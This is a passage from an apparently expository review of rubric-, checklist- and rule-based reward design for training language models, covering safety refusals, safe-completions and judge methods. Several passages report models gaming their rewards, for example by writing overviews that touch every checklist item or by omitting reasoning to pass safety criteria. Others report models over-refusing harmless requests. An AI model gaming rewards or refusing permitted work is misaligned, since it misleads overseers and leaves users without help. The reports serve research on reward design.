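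The arms also differed in their supervised fine-tuning data, since annotators wrote the ideal responses for one and a model wrote them for the other. In the rule-based arm, an automatic system chose the response type for each prompt, and it agreed with the human choice for only 85% of the requests it marked as safe. The automated evaluation reused the propositions from training, which favors the rule-based arm, although the researchers' own judgments gave the same ordering. The experiment is a fair test of two ways to build a safety reward, but it can't isolate the effect of splitting a judgment into criteria.

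### Why refusals suit written rules

Safety behavior suits rule-based rewards because much of it is visible in the text. The largest grader was 99% accurate in judging whether a response was insulting and 98% accurate in judging whether it declined. Its lowest accuracy, 83%, was on whether a response was complete and accurate, the proposition closest to an overall judgment of quality. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to apply to tasks such as writing a good essay. For such tasks, they suggest using rules for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for coherence.

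Written rules also expose decisions that annotators would otherwise make for themselves. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favored responses to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people elsewhere. The rules for soft refusals therefore count naming specific resources as a flaw. A developer using human ratings might have to collect new ones to make the same change.

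The rules can still describe the wrong behavior. For a hard refusal, OpenAI's 2024 rules treated anything beyond a brief apology and refusal as a fault. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that training models either to comply or refuse was brittle. They describe two requests for the same details about igniting fireworks material, one that sounded like a technical exercise and one that sounded slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and flatly refused the second. The reward they propose gives credit for safe general information and constructive alternatives, which the 2024 rules would have penalized.

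### Mixing safety and helpfulness in newer models

In the 2024 experiment, dropping the helpfulness score on safety prompts lowered the policy's answer rate on safe requests by only 2.4 points, which is within the noise. This result probably understates the score's value, because the policy still received the score on all other prompts and the measures recorded whether it answered, not how well. A reward based only on safety does not favor a good answer over a refusal.

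In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model trained with a safety classifier's verdict as its only reward became almost perfectly safe by refusing to an extreme degree. The Qwen team then tried a hybrid reward. A response that passes both a safety check and a refusal check receives its score from a preference model trained on HelpSteer2. An unsafe response gets the lower of that score and −10, and a refusal gets the lower of that score and −5. Training with this reward raised the model's safety rate from about 60% to more than 97% without the extreme refusals. The refusal check and the preference score were introduced at the same time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

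The cap also prevents any amount of apparent helpfulness from compensating for an unsafe answer, which can happen when scores are added. In the car example, if the instructions had a helpfulness score of 7 instead of 2, their total would be 4.1, more than the brief refusal's 3.3. Yuan and colleagues get a similar effect by multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, so a seriously unsafe response gets no reward and a safe but useless one gets little.

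OpenAI used this product to train GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of responses as safe for the version trained with the product, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. The reviewers found the version trained with the product more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is strong evidence for rewarding safe help, but the two versions had different targets as well as different rewards. The product also uses only two broad scores, so the gain didn't come from a longer list of criteria.

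*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of finer criteria, using models that act through software tools. Its reward scores the choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and helpfulness against yes-or-no criteria that GPT-5.1 writes for each task. Programs check nearly all the criteria. The paper compares this reward with a simple rule about tool use and refusal, and with a single safety verdict from Qwen3Guard. Training used GRPO with the same main settings for all three. Risk is the average over four safety tests, and utility measures whether the model can still call tools correctly.

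| Reward | Risk, Qwen3-8B | Utility, Qwen3-8B | Risk, Qwen3-14B | Utility, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.7% | 83.7% | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Simple rule | 24.2% | 80.8% | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| One safety verdict | 26.0% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 82.3% |
| Detailed criteria | 15.9% | 79.5% | 24.8% | 82.5% |

On the smaller model, the detailed criteria left about a third less risk than the simple rule did. On the larger one, the advantage was only 1.6 points. On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, both coarse rewards destroyed the model's ability to use tools, while the detailed reward lowered risk from 37.1% to 28.2% and slightly improved utility. Loye and colleagues also included a penalty for missing reasoning in the detailed reward, because the policy could otherwise satisfy the safety criteria by leaving the reasoning out.

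*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) splits the safety reward for reasoning models into four parts: recognizing the risk, avoiding harmful content, keeping the reasoning consistent with the answer, and offering useful alternatives. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 92.8% on the paper's safety tests, compared with 78.7% when trained with GRPO and a single safety verdict. Most of that gap comes from a test that also grades the reasoning, which the detailed reward targets. The full method also adds initial fine-tuning, selected training prompts and a technique for protecting reasoning ability, so the gain can't all be attributed to the criteria. Tests that removed individual parts of the reward are more informative: without the part about harmful content, the model's success rate against one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 98.4% to 66.4%.

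More safety criteria didn't prevent over-refusal. Sun and colleagues' model refused 48% of harmless test requests, compared with 5% for the original model, before they added benign prompts and rewards for answering them. This change reduced the refusal rate to 22% but also lowered the average safety score from 99.0% to 96.1%. They also found that a much weaker grader gave nearly the same safety scores as GPT-4o, 97.5% against 98.7%. But that comparison covers only harmful requests, and in OpenAI's experiments the weaker graders hurt performance on safe ones.

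The relative weights matter most when criteria conflict. Sun and colleagues got the best results by equally weighting the parts of their safety reward, which mostly support one another. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that interpret images as well as text, with a reward that includes a safety score and a penalty for refusing benign requests. When these two had nearly equal weights in early experiments, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests, so the researchers made the safety weight much larger.

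## Checklists and rubrics against learned reward models

OpenAI could write its safety propositions by hand because the same safety policy applied to every prompt, but most requests need their own criteria. A translation has to be complete, for example, while another reply might have to stay within 50 words. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a checklist for each instruction. They then compared models trained on the checklist scores with models trained on scores from learned reward models.

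### From an instruction to a preference pair

The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a model to turn the instruction into yes-or-no questions, but the questions may only repeat the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues instead had four small Qwen2.5 models answer each instruction, which produced responses of varying quality. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used these responses to list the ways a response could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100. When the researchers compared both kinds of checklist for 50 instructions, they preferred the response-based one 56% of the time and the direct one 38% of the time.

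The large model also acts as the judge. It scores a response on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 scores per item to reduce noise. If a program can check an item exactly, such as whether a certain word appears, they average the program's result (0 or 100) with the judge's score.

One prompt in the data asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Its checklist has two equally weighted items, whether the text is in Spanish and whether the translation is accurate and complete. One response was correct, and another was a jumble of words and symbols from several languages. The program for the first item passed both, but the judge gave the jumble zero. Assuming only the first item had a program, the jumble scores 50 on that item and 0 on the other, for a total of 25, while the correct translation scores about 96. Without a checklist, the same judge had given both responses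 100.

Viswanathan and colleagues took 130,000 instructions from real conversations and sampled two responses to each from the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest score gap on any single checklist item and labeled the response with the higher weighted average as the better one. They then trained the policy with DPO, using only these preference pairs.

In early experiments, the policy sometimes learned to write a high-level overview instead of an answer. An overview can touch on every checklist item without doing what the user asked, which is presumably why it scored well. The prompt-specific items didn't rule this out, so the researchers fixed it by adding a general item to every checklist, with the maximum weight. This item requires the response to address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and use a tone that suits the context.

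### Results by benchmark

Viswanathan and colleagues trained the same policy on preferences from five sources. Two were reward models, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork and the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM, which combines scores for several attributes. For the other three, the 72-billion-parameter judge gave responses one overall rating, rated them on four fixed criteria, or evaluated them with checklists. The first three benchmarks in the table test whether responses meet explicit constraints. The last two compare answers to general requests, with adjustments for style or length.

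| Source of preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 82.6 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 79.4 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 81.2 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, one overall rating | 81.5 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, four fixed criteria | 80.8 | 80.0 | 74.6 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Judge, checklists | 84.4 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

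Checklists were the only source that improved the policy on all five benchmarks, and they gave the best result on all three tests of explicit constraints. On general requests, Skywork produced a better policy than checklists did, by 1.9 points on Arena-Hard and 4.4 on AlpacaEval. Even the four fixed criteria did slightly better than checklists on AlpacaEval. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following detailed instructions but not for answering general requests. This makes sense because a checklist drawn from an instruction mostly covers what the instruction asks for, and people often prefer an answer for qualities the instruction didn't mention.

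The reward models were also better at predicting people's preferences. Skywork's accuracy was 98.1% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 93.0% on its safety questions, compared with 88.5% and 71.4% for the checklist score. As in the experiments that trained T5 policies with reward models of varying accuracy, benchmark accuracy was a poor predictor of which signal would train the better policy.

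### The same judge without a checklist

Comparing checklists with Skywork changes the grading model as well as the label format. The checklist policy benefits from a 72-billion-parameter judge that reads every response during data collection. A reward model has only its own pretrained network, which is often smaller, and what it learned from preference labels. The checklists might have done better because a larger model did the grading.

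Access to the larger model was not enough by itself to improve the policy on most benchmarks. The overall-rating arm used the same judge as the checklist arm, nearly the same prompt and the same 25 samples per rating, but it did worse than checklists on every benchmark and worse than no training on four of the five. Fine-tuning the policy to imitate the larger model's own answers also lowered most scores.

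Programs account for some of the difference. On FollowBench, the starting policy met all of a prompt's constraints 71.4% of the time. The rate was 70.3% after training on overall ratings, 73.8% after training on checklists scored only by the judge, and 75.3% after training on checklists scored by both the judge and programs. With the same judge, using checklists instead of overall ratings raised the rate by about 3.5 points.

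That comparison still doesn't hold the amount of judging fixed. With 25 samples per item, a five-item checklist needs 125 scores per response, while an overall rating needs 25. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained policies on checklist scores averaged over 3, 5 or 10 samples per item. On IFEval and InFoBench, these policies did about as well as the one trained with 25. With three samples per item, a five-item checklist needs 15 scores, fewer than the overall rating, so extra judging probably doesn't explain the checklists' advantage on those two benchmarks. On FollowBench, fewer samples made the gains less consistent.

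Grading the responses took by far the most compute, at 92 hours on eight H100 processors, compared with about three hours for training the policy. Grading time fell to 40 hours with five samples per item. A developer who already has a suitable reward model can score the same responses with one short call each.

### Extracting rubrics from preferences

Viswanathan and colleagues used no human preference labels. Several methods from 2026 use these labels, but to produce written criteria instead of a scoring model.

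*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 preference pairs to train a model that writes rubrics and another 3,000 to train a judge that applies them. For each pair, a 235-billion-parameter teacher analyzes both responses on the relevant dimensions, quoting evidence for each point, and then writes a short rubric that explains why one response won. The researchers discard the rubric if a judge that follows it picks the wrong response. An 8-billion-parameter model then learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the two responses.

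With a trained judge of the same size, this system averaged 87.0% on three reward-model benchmarks, compared with 81.4% for the best scalar reward model tested, which has 70 billion parameters. The scalar model was ahead on RewardBench, 95.1% to 92.0%. The rubric system's advantage came mostly from RM-Bench's hardest pairs, where it got 81.0% right and the scalar model got 44.8%. But Liu and colleagues compared their system with scalar models from an earlier generation. A newer one, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, scores 92.8% on RM-Bench as a whole, compared with 85.8% for the 8-billion-parameter rubric system.

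*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, in which one 8-billion-parameter model writes a rubric from the prompt alone and another, the judge, uses it to choose between two responses. After both models are trained on synthetic examples, reinforcement learning rewards them when the choice matches the preference label. The researchers train the judge while the rubric writer stays fixed, then switch. Starting with the rubric writer instead lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%, probably because an untrained judge gives noisy rewards. The labels came from the general-purpose part of OpenRubrics, a dataset of 35,600 examples.

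Xu and colleagues then used their judge to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy as Viswanathan and colleagues. With DPO, the policy averaged 51.7 over the adjusted and unadjusted versions of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 47.9 for the Skywork policy and 44.1 for the checklist policy. It also scored higher than both on IFEval. A rubric-based reward can therefore beat a 27-billion-parameter reward model on general requests without a 72-billion-parameter judge, although the two 8-billion-parameter models come from a newer family than Skywork's. Small score differences between these studies also call for caution, because when Xu and colleagues reran the InFoBench evaluation of the checklist policy, it scored 81.5 instead of the published 84.1.

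*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improves a judge's written guidelines instead of training the judge. The method, OpenRS, uses about 2,000 human-labeled pairs to refine these guidelines, called a "meta-rubric", which cover how to choose criteria and weights. A model proposes edits, a judge applies each edited version to the labeled pairs, and the search keeps the versions whose verdicts match the labels most often. The editing model receives only the resulting accuracy, never the pairs. To compare two new responses, the judge lists their differences, writes criteria that fit those differences, and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A weighted average of these scores decides the winner.

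For images, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) builds a rubric from as few as 100 preference pairs. A vision-language model explains each preference as a set of criteria, checks that they lead to the right choice, and merges the criteria that pass into one rubric for the task. On HPDv3, a large test of image preferences, the rubric raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 76.6% to 78.3%. HPSv3, a trained scalar model, reached 76.9%, higher than both GPT-5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with rubrics. On a different benchmark of generated images, HPSv3 fell to 60.2%, below all three judges with rubrics.

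### A comparison with the same base model

OpenRS provides the most closely matched comparison between a rubric-guided judge and a scalar reward model, because one version of each starts from Qwen3-8B. The scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on 26 million preference pairs.

| Benchmark | OpenRS | Scalar reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 75.1% | 78.2% |
| PPE, Chinese preferences | 73.5% | 76.4% |
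| RM-Bench | 92.4% | 82.6% |
| JudgeBench | 89.5% | 73.4% |
| Average | 82.6% | 77.6% |

OpenRS has the higher average, but the scalar model wins on two of the four benchmarks, PPE and RewardBench 2. PPE records which outputs people preferred. On RewardBench 2, OpenRS was only 26.9% accurate on precise instructions. OpenRS has large leads on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where writing out a comparison should help most because correctness usually decides the winner. Both systems use the same base model, but OpenRS uses more computation at test time. The scalar model outputs a number immediately, whereas OpenRS writes out differences, criteria and verdicts twice, once for each order of the responses.

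The base model matters as much as the method. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of the same scalar model averaged 84.3%, more than OpenRS with Qwen3-8B. With a 235-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS reached 89.4%.

Jia and colleagues also trained policies with this larger judge and with a scalar reward model, using the same starting policy and training data. The policy trained with OpenRS averaged 71.3 over five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for the one trained with the scalar model. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing, so the policy may have picked up some of the judge's skill at judging. On the other four benchmarks, the differences ranged from −1.0 to +4.2 points.

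### What the preference labels contribute

These methods need thousands of labels or fewer, while the scalar model used 26 million. These counts leave out everything the judge had already learned, including from any preference data its developers used before releasing it, so they don't show that written criteria make labels thousands of times more informative. The rubrics might come from the new labels, or they might consist of criteria a capable model could have listed without them.

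Several results suggest that the judge could already supply most of the criteria. Viswanathan and colleagues got useful checklists with no preference labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an untrained 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.6% with a rubric writer trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0% with one trained on 12,000. The larger set should have helped more if each pair added new information about what people want. One hundred binary labels carry at most 100 bits, roughly the information in twenty words of English, so they can help a model choose among criteria but can't supply most of a rubric's content.

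*Auto-Rubric as Reward* similarly concludes that judges have the knowledge they need but lack a structured way to apply it. Its best evidence comes from a comparison in which Gemini 3.1 Pro always made the choices and only the model that wrote the rubric changed. Accuracy was 75.9% with no rubric, 77.5% with one written by the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, and 79.2% with one written by Gemini. The smaller model probably had little knowledge about images that Gemini lacked, so its rubric must have helped mainly by directing Gemini's attention or by passing on information from the labels.

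The bigger improvement in the same paper came from human examples. Without a rubric, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 84.5% of pairs in one order and 49.9% with the images swapped. Its rubric raised these figures only to 86.0% and 54.4%. When the prompt for writing the rubric also included human preferences with reasons, the figures rose to 90.1% and 79.8%. The examples came from the benchmarks' own training data, so they may have conveyed those annotators' tastes, information a judge can't be expected to have already.

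OpenRS provides further evidence that labels matter. Its search started from expert-written guidelines. With the same prompt, the 235-billion-parameter judge scored 85.4% on RewardBench 2 using the original guidelines and 90.7% using those produced by the search. The judge model was the same in both cases, so the 2,000 labels used in the search added about five points by changing what the guidelines emphasized.

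Criteria can also seem more valuable than they are when the model that writes them is shown both responses first, as in CDRRM and OpenRS. The model could pick the better response and then write criteria that favor it, so that the rubric would record a holistic judgment instead of guiding one. When Jia and colleagues had the judge write criteria from the prompt alone, accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 90.7% to 86.2%. Some of that drop reflects the loss of a real benefit, since seeing how the responses differ helps a judge write relevant criteria. Rubric-ARM avoids the problem because its rubric writer is never shown the responses.

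Liu and colleagues' ablation shows how much the rubric's content matters when the judge stays the same. Qwen3-8B averaged 76.4% with no rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a writer trained on the teacher's one-step explanations, and 85.8% with rubrics based on the detailed comparison of responses. Because the teacher was a far larger model, the improvement combines information from the labels with the teacher's knowledge. Repeating the extraction with shuffled labels would help separate the two.

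Expert comments may reveal more than preferences do when the criteria are unusual. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) learned rubrics from reviewers' comments on particular passages, then tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could use them to predict the comments on new documents. Another model call scored each prediction from 0 to 10. On student essays, the learned rubric raised the average only from 7.98 to 8.71, because the model could already predict most of the reviewers' comments without it. On cybersecurity documents, the average rose from 1.18 to 7.43, but a language model had generated those comments from a fixed reference rubric, so there was a definite set of criteria to recover. On real reviews of research proposals, the average rose only from 3.00 to 3.42, which was within the variation between runs.

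The labels seem to have done more to select and weight criteria than to supply them. If so, a few thousand labels would be enough when users' preferences roughly match the judge's predictions, but too few when their preferences are unusual.

### Training a reward model on rubric scores

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) turn rubrics back into preferences. They score Chinese legal answers on style, legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decisions) and the chain of reasoning. Their rubrics often gave the same score to answers of different quality. These ties don't help in choosing an answer, and they weaken the signal for GRPO.

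The researchers therefore collected answers from five models and scored them with the rubrics. They paired answers with different scores, including pairs with small gaps near the top of the scale and pairs with larger gaps, then trained a separate Bradley-Terry reward model for each dimension. Each model gives a continuous score, so it can separate answers that the rubric scores equally, and it scores new text without a judge or a reference answer.

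In the table, each method picks an answer from several candidates. Style is the percentage of times the method picks a real court text over a generated one, and the other columns are benchmark scores for the chosen answers.

| Method of choosing | Style | Elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance or average candidate | 50.0 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Rubric score | 79.0 | 60.3 | 47.8 |
| Reward model for that dimension | 81.8 | 66.3 | 50.5 |
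| One merged reward model | 69.8 | 65.8 | 46.8 |
| General reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2) | 78.5 | 68.0 | 50.2 |

The reward models did better than the rubrics that had labeled their training data, likely in part because they break ties and average out errors in individual rubric scores. But the general reward model, which hadn't trained on these rubrics, also did better than the rubrics on legal elements and reasoning. Much of the advantage may therefore come simply from having a continuous score. Merging the three reward models by adding up their weight changes saved computation but lost most of the improvement in reasoning and much of the improvement in style.

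Using the separate models as rewards for GRPO raised the policy's score on legal elements from 60.6 to 66.7, while rewarding correct final answers raised it only to 60.9. The gain on reasoning was 0.4 points. Cai and colleagues didn't include a policy trained directly on the rubric scores, so the comparison doesn't show how much the ties would have harmed training.

### Editing what a preference model has inferred

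A rubric lets a developer change one criterion without collecting new comparisons. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) offers similar control over a model that learns from overall choices. Such a model can normally attribute a choice to any difference between the options. For example, someone who picks *The Color Purple* over a parody film might want emotional depth or might just dislike that sort of humor.

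The method has a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity. For each dimension, it finds a direction in the numerical representation of the options that tracks how much of that quality each has. A person's preferences are then described by weights $\theta$, one for each named dimension, instead of thousands of unnamed weights.

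After each choice, the system can state what it would infer, for example that the person loves highly emotional films, and the person can remove or change the statement. The corrections produce a second estimate of the weights, $\bar\theta$, and the final fit balances the two sources:

$$\min_\theta\; -\sum_t \log \sigma\big(s_t\, u_t^\top \theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

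Here $u_t$ is the difference between the two options on the named dimensions, and $s_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 otherwise. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them toward the person's corrections with strength $\mu$.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 choosing films. Each person made 20 choices. Restricting the model to the named dimensions, rather than to the same number of random ones, improved its predictions of held-out choices by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films, with no extra work from the participants.

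Corrections helped less consistently. Letting people confirm or remove each statement added 4.5 points for dilemmas but nothing measurable for films (−0.7). Letting them choose a level, from wanting to skip something to loving it, added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The benefit of corrections was largest after only a few choices and shrank as more came in.

People preferred the edited summaries of their tastes in every condition, including one where editing hadn't improved the predictions. A user's approval of a preference profile is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. The approach also hasn't been tested for training language models. The researchers derived 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, such as conciseness and depth, but these captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% for films and dilemmas. No participants tried to edit the chatbot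 dimensions.

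## Judging criteria one at a time or all at once

A developer can have the judge give a separate verdict on each criterion in a rubric and combine the verdicts with a formula, or have it read the whole rubric and give one overall score. An overall score is a holistic judgment, even when detailed criteria inform it. Under the criterion dilution theorem, separate verdicts are better for learning about a single criterion, but the policy usually trains on the combined reward, so the formula matters too.

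### A weighted sum or one informed rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 20,000 science prompts. OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer, with 7.5 items on average. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in one of five ways:

- separate verdicts on the prompt's own rubric, combined in a weighted sum
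- one rating from 1 to 10 after reading that rubric
- separate verdicts on four generic criteria, the same for every prompt
- one rating from 1 to 10 without a rubric
- one rating from 1 to 10 by comparison with the reference answer

They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The single rating with a rubric worked best overall. It beat the rating without a rubric by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, and it narrowly beat the rating based on the reference answer. The generic criteria did worse because they missed what each prompt required.

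The criteria clearly improved the reward, but the policy could benefit without the judge giving a separate verdict on each one. The weighted sum needed about seven times as many judge calls as the single rating and still did slightly worse, so extra computation can't explain this result. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the weighted sum's lower score to its fixed weights, which they call brittle. In a later test, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the labels apparently didn't help much.

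The wording of some rubric items may also have hurt the weighted sum. One published medical rubric includes the pitfall "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". A judge that sees only this item could answer yes when a response leaves out the warning, and the formula would then reward the omission. A judge that reads the whole rubric can infer that the item describes a mistake. Pitfalls make up 13% of the medical items, but Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in their science example, so it's unclear how often this problem occurred.

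Showing a rubric to a 7-billion-parameter judge raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the rubric made almost no difference (24.9% and 25.0%).

### Comparing responses with one another

Motwani and colleagues changed the judging in another way, by having the judge pick the better of two responses instead of scoring each one. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories and used a frozen copy of the untrained model as the judge. Their rubric has 13 general criteria, such as plot coherence and originality. In the full method, the judge compares every pair of stories in a group of eight on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of its comparisons it wins. Training follows a curriculum that starts with one criterion and gradually adds the others.

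The table compares this method with versions that lack the comparisons, the curriculum or both. GPT-5.2 judged all three benchmarks. The first two columns of results show how often the trained model beat the untrained one. The last column shows scores for stories that have to include ten elements. The untrained model scored 77.0 on this benchmark.

| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 | Required elements |
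|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute whole-rubric scores | 57.5% | 61.1% | 80.3 |
| Absolute scores with the curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% | 79.6 |
| Pairwise rewards without the curriculum | 69.6% | 68.2% | 82.0 |
| Pairwise rewards with the curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% | 80.9 |

Pairwise rewards account for most of the improvement. Adding the curriculum gained another 4.3 points on FictionBench and 1.1 on Creative Writing v3, but lost 1.1 on the third benchmark. A FictionBench evaluation uses only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so a single win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. When Motwani and colleagues put the criteria in three random orders, the win rates ranged from 73.9% to 81.0% on FictionBench and from 51.4% to 72.1% on Creative Writing v3. The order of the criteria, or chance, therefore made more difference than having a curriculum.

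The experiment also can't show whether comparing stories on separate criteria is better than comparing them on the whole rubric. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies how the judge compared stories in the 69.6% arm. The arm is called "Pairwise RaR", after Rubrics as Rewards, which Motwani and colleagues define as giving the judge the whole rubric, so the judge probably considered all 13 criteria at once. If so, the full method changed both the verdicts, by making them separate, and the curriculum, and either change could explain the last 4.3 points. If the judge already compared the stories on each criterion separately, only the curriculum changed.

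Pairwise rewards have an advantage whether or not the judge considers criteria separately. Every comparison has a winner and a loser, so the average reward in a group stays at one half and the stories never all tie. Absolute scores, by contrast, climbed toward their maximum during training while the win rate showed no consistent improvement. But forcing a choice helps only if the judge picks the better response more often than chance. Motwani and colleagues show that the expected gain from keeping the judge's favorite of two responses depends on how much they differ in quality and how often the judge is right. If they differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the expected gain is $0.2 \times (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.04$. If the judge can't tell them apart, the expected gain is zero, even though one response still gets a higher reward.

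Three professional annotators preferred the fully trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 70.5% of comparisons. They didn't compare its stories with those of models trained on the other rewards.

### Health answers and single criteria

Pairwise judging mattered much less for health questions. Motwani and colleagues trained the same model on HealthBench with 13 general medical criteria and measured its improvement over the untrained model. HealthBench's consensus subset uses only criteria that several medical professionals validated.

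| Training reward | Full HealthBench | Consensus subset |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute whole-rubric scores | +8.3% | +7.5% |
| Rubrics written for each prompt | +13.5% | +10.5% |
| Absolute scores with the curriculum | +13.4% | +23.9% |
| Pairwise rewards with the curriculum | +14.6% | +25.4% |

With the curriculum in place, comparisons added only 1.2 points on the full benchmark and 1.5 on the subset. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because medical criteria are easier to check. A judge can usually tell whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but may have trouble scoring a story's plot without another story to compare it with. The curriculum was far more useful on HealthBench than in fiction, where it didn't help without pairwise rewards. Its changing weights presumably require a separate score for each criterion, so some of the gain could come from the separate scores.

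Motwani and colleagues also trained models on a single writing criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked near step 100 and then declined. Their writing curriculum therefore changes criteria every 100 steps.

Eight stories form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on all 13 criteria takes 364 judgments per prompt, while scoring each story once on the whole rubric takes eight. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a tournament could recover much of the same ranking with fewer comparisons.

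### When every response gets the same verdict

Yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria often produce ties, even when the criteria have different weights. In the rubric for the seasons question, naming the tilt is worth 1.0, mentioning the southern hemisphere 0.7 and staying short 0.3. A response that meets only the first criterion gets the same reward, 1.0, as one that meets only the other two.

A verdict can also have no effect on the training signal. If every response in a group mentions the tilt, each receives the same credit for it, and GRPO removes that credit when it subtracts the group's average reward. The same happens if no response mentions it. Raising the criterion's weight doesn't help, because it changes every reward in the group by the same amount.

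This is common in practice. *RuACT* (2026) tracked 122,768 prompt-criterion pairs while training Qwen3-4B on Gunjal and colleagues' medical data. Every response passed in 35.7% of the pairs and every response failed in 25.2%, so about 61% of the pairs contributed nothing to the comparison within their group.

The two cases need different remedies. When every response fails a criterion, the policy may be able to meet it but rarely do so without being prompted. On a sample of 100 such criteria, the untrained model's responses passed 1.1% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 91.3% of the time when the criterion was added. The researchers therefore use a copy of the model with the failed criteria in its prompt as a teacher for the policy, which gets only the ordinary prompt. They do this only when a response generated with the criteria in the prompt outscores every response generated without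 them.

When every response passes, the criterion may be too coarse. A separate judge that rated how well responses met a criterion found differences in 71% of these cases. The method splits such a criterion into narrower ones and keeps up to three that some responses pass and others fail. For the seasons question, "mentions the opposite seasons in the south" might become "explains why the seasons are reversed" and "gives an example for a particular month". Half of the original criterion's weight moves to the narrower criteria, so the topic doesn't count for more overall.

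The table shows average scores on four medical and scientific benchmarks.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.0% | 56.5% |
| Reweighted criteria | 45.3% | 57.3% |
| Splitting criteria that all responses pass | 47.0% | 57.3% |
| Teaching criteria that all responses fail | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| Splitting and teaching | 47.2% | 59.1% |

On the larger model, splitting criteria alone did no better than reweighting. Reweighting can't restore a lost verdict, but it can shift weight among the criteria that do separate the responses, which apparently helped about as much. The narrower criteria did carry information, though. They raised the rewards' agreement with an independent judge from 57.7% to 60.8%, while shuffling their verdicts lowered it to 53.6%, so breaking ties alone would not have produced the gain.

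A single informed rating may also have done well for Gunjal and colleagues partly because it can distinguish among responses that all pass. When two responses both meet a criterion, a judge that rates from 1 to 10 can give the better one a higher score, whereas a yes-or-no verdict treats them alike. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

One way to reduce ties is to score each criterion by the judge's confidence, $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$, as *RLBFF* does. But Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that when these scores are added up, criteria with equal weights can have very different effects on the total, because judges separate passes from failures more sharply on some criteria than on others.

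Suppose a judge scores responses on three criteria and gives 0 for each failure. A pass earns 30 on the first criterion, because the judge is very sure about it, and 10 on each of the other two. Response C passes only the second and third criteria, and response D passes only the first. C meets more criteria, but D has a higher average score, 10 compared with 6.7.

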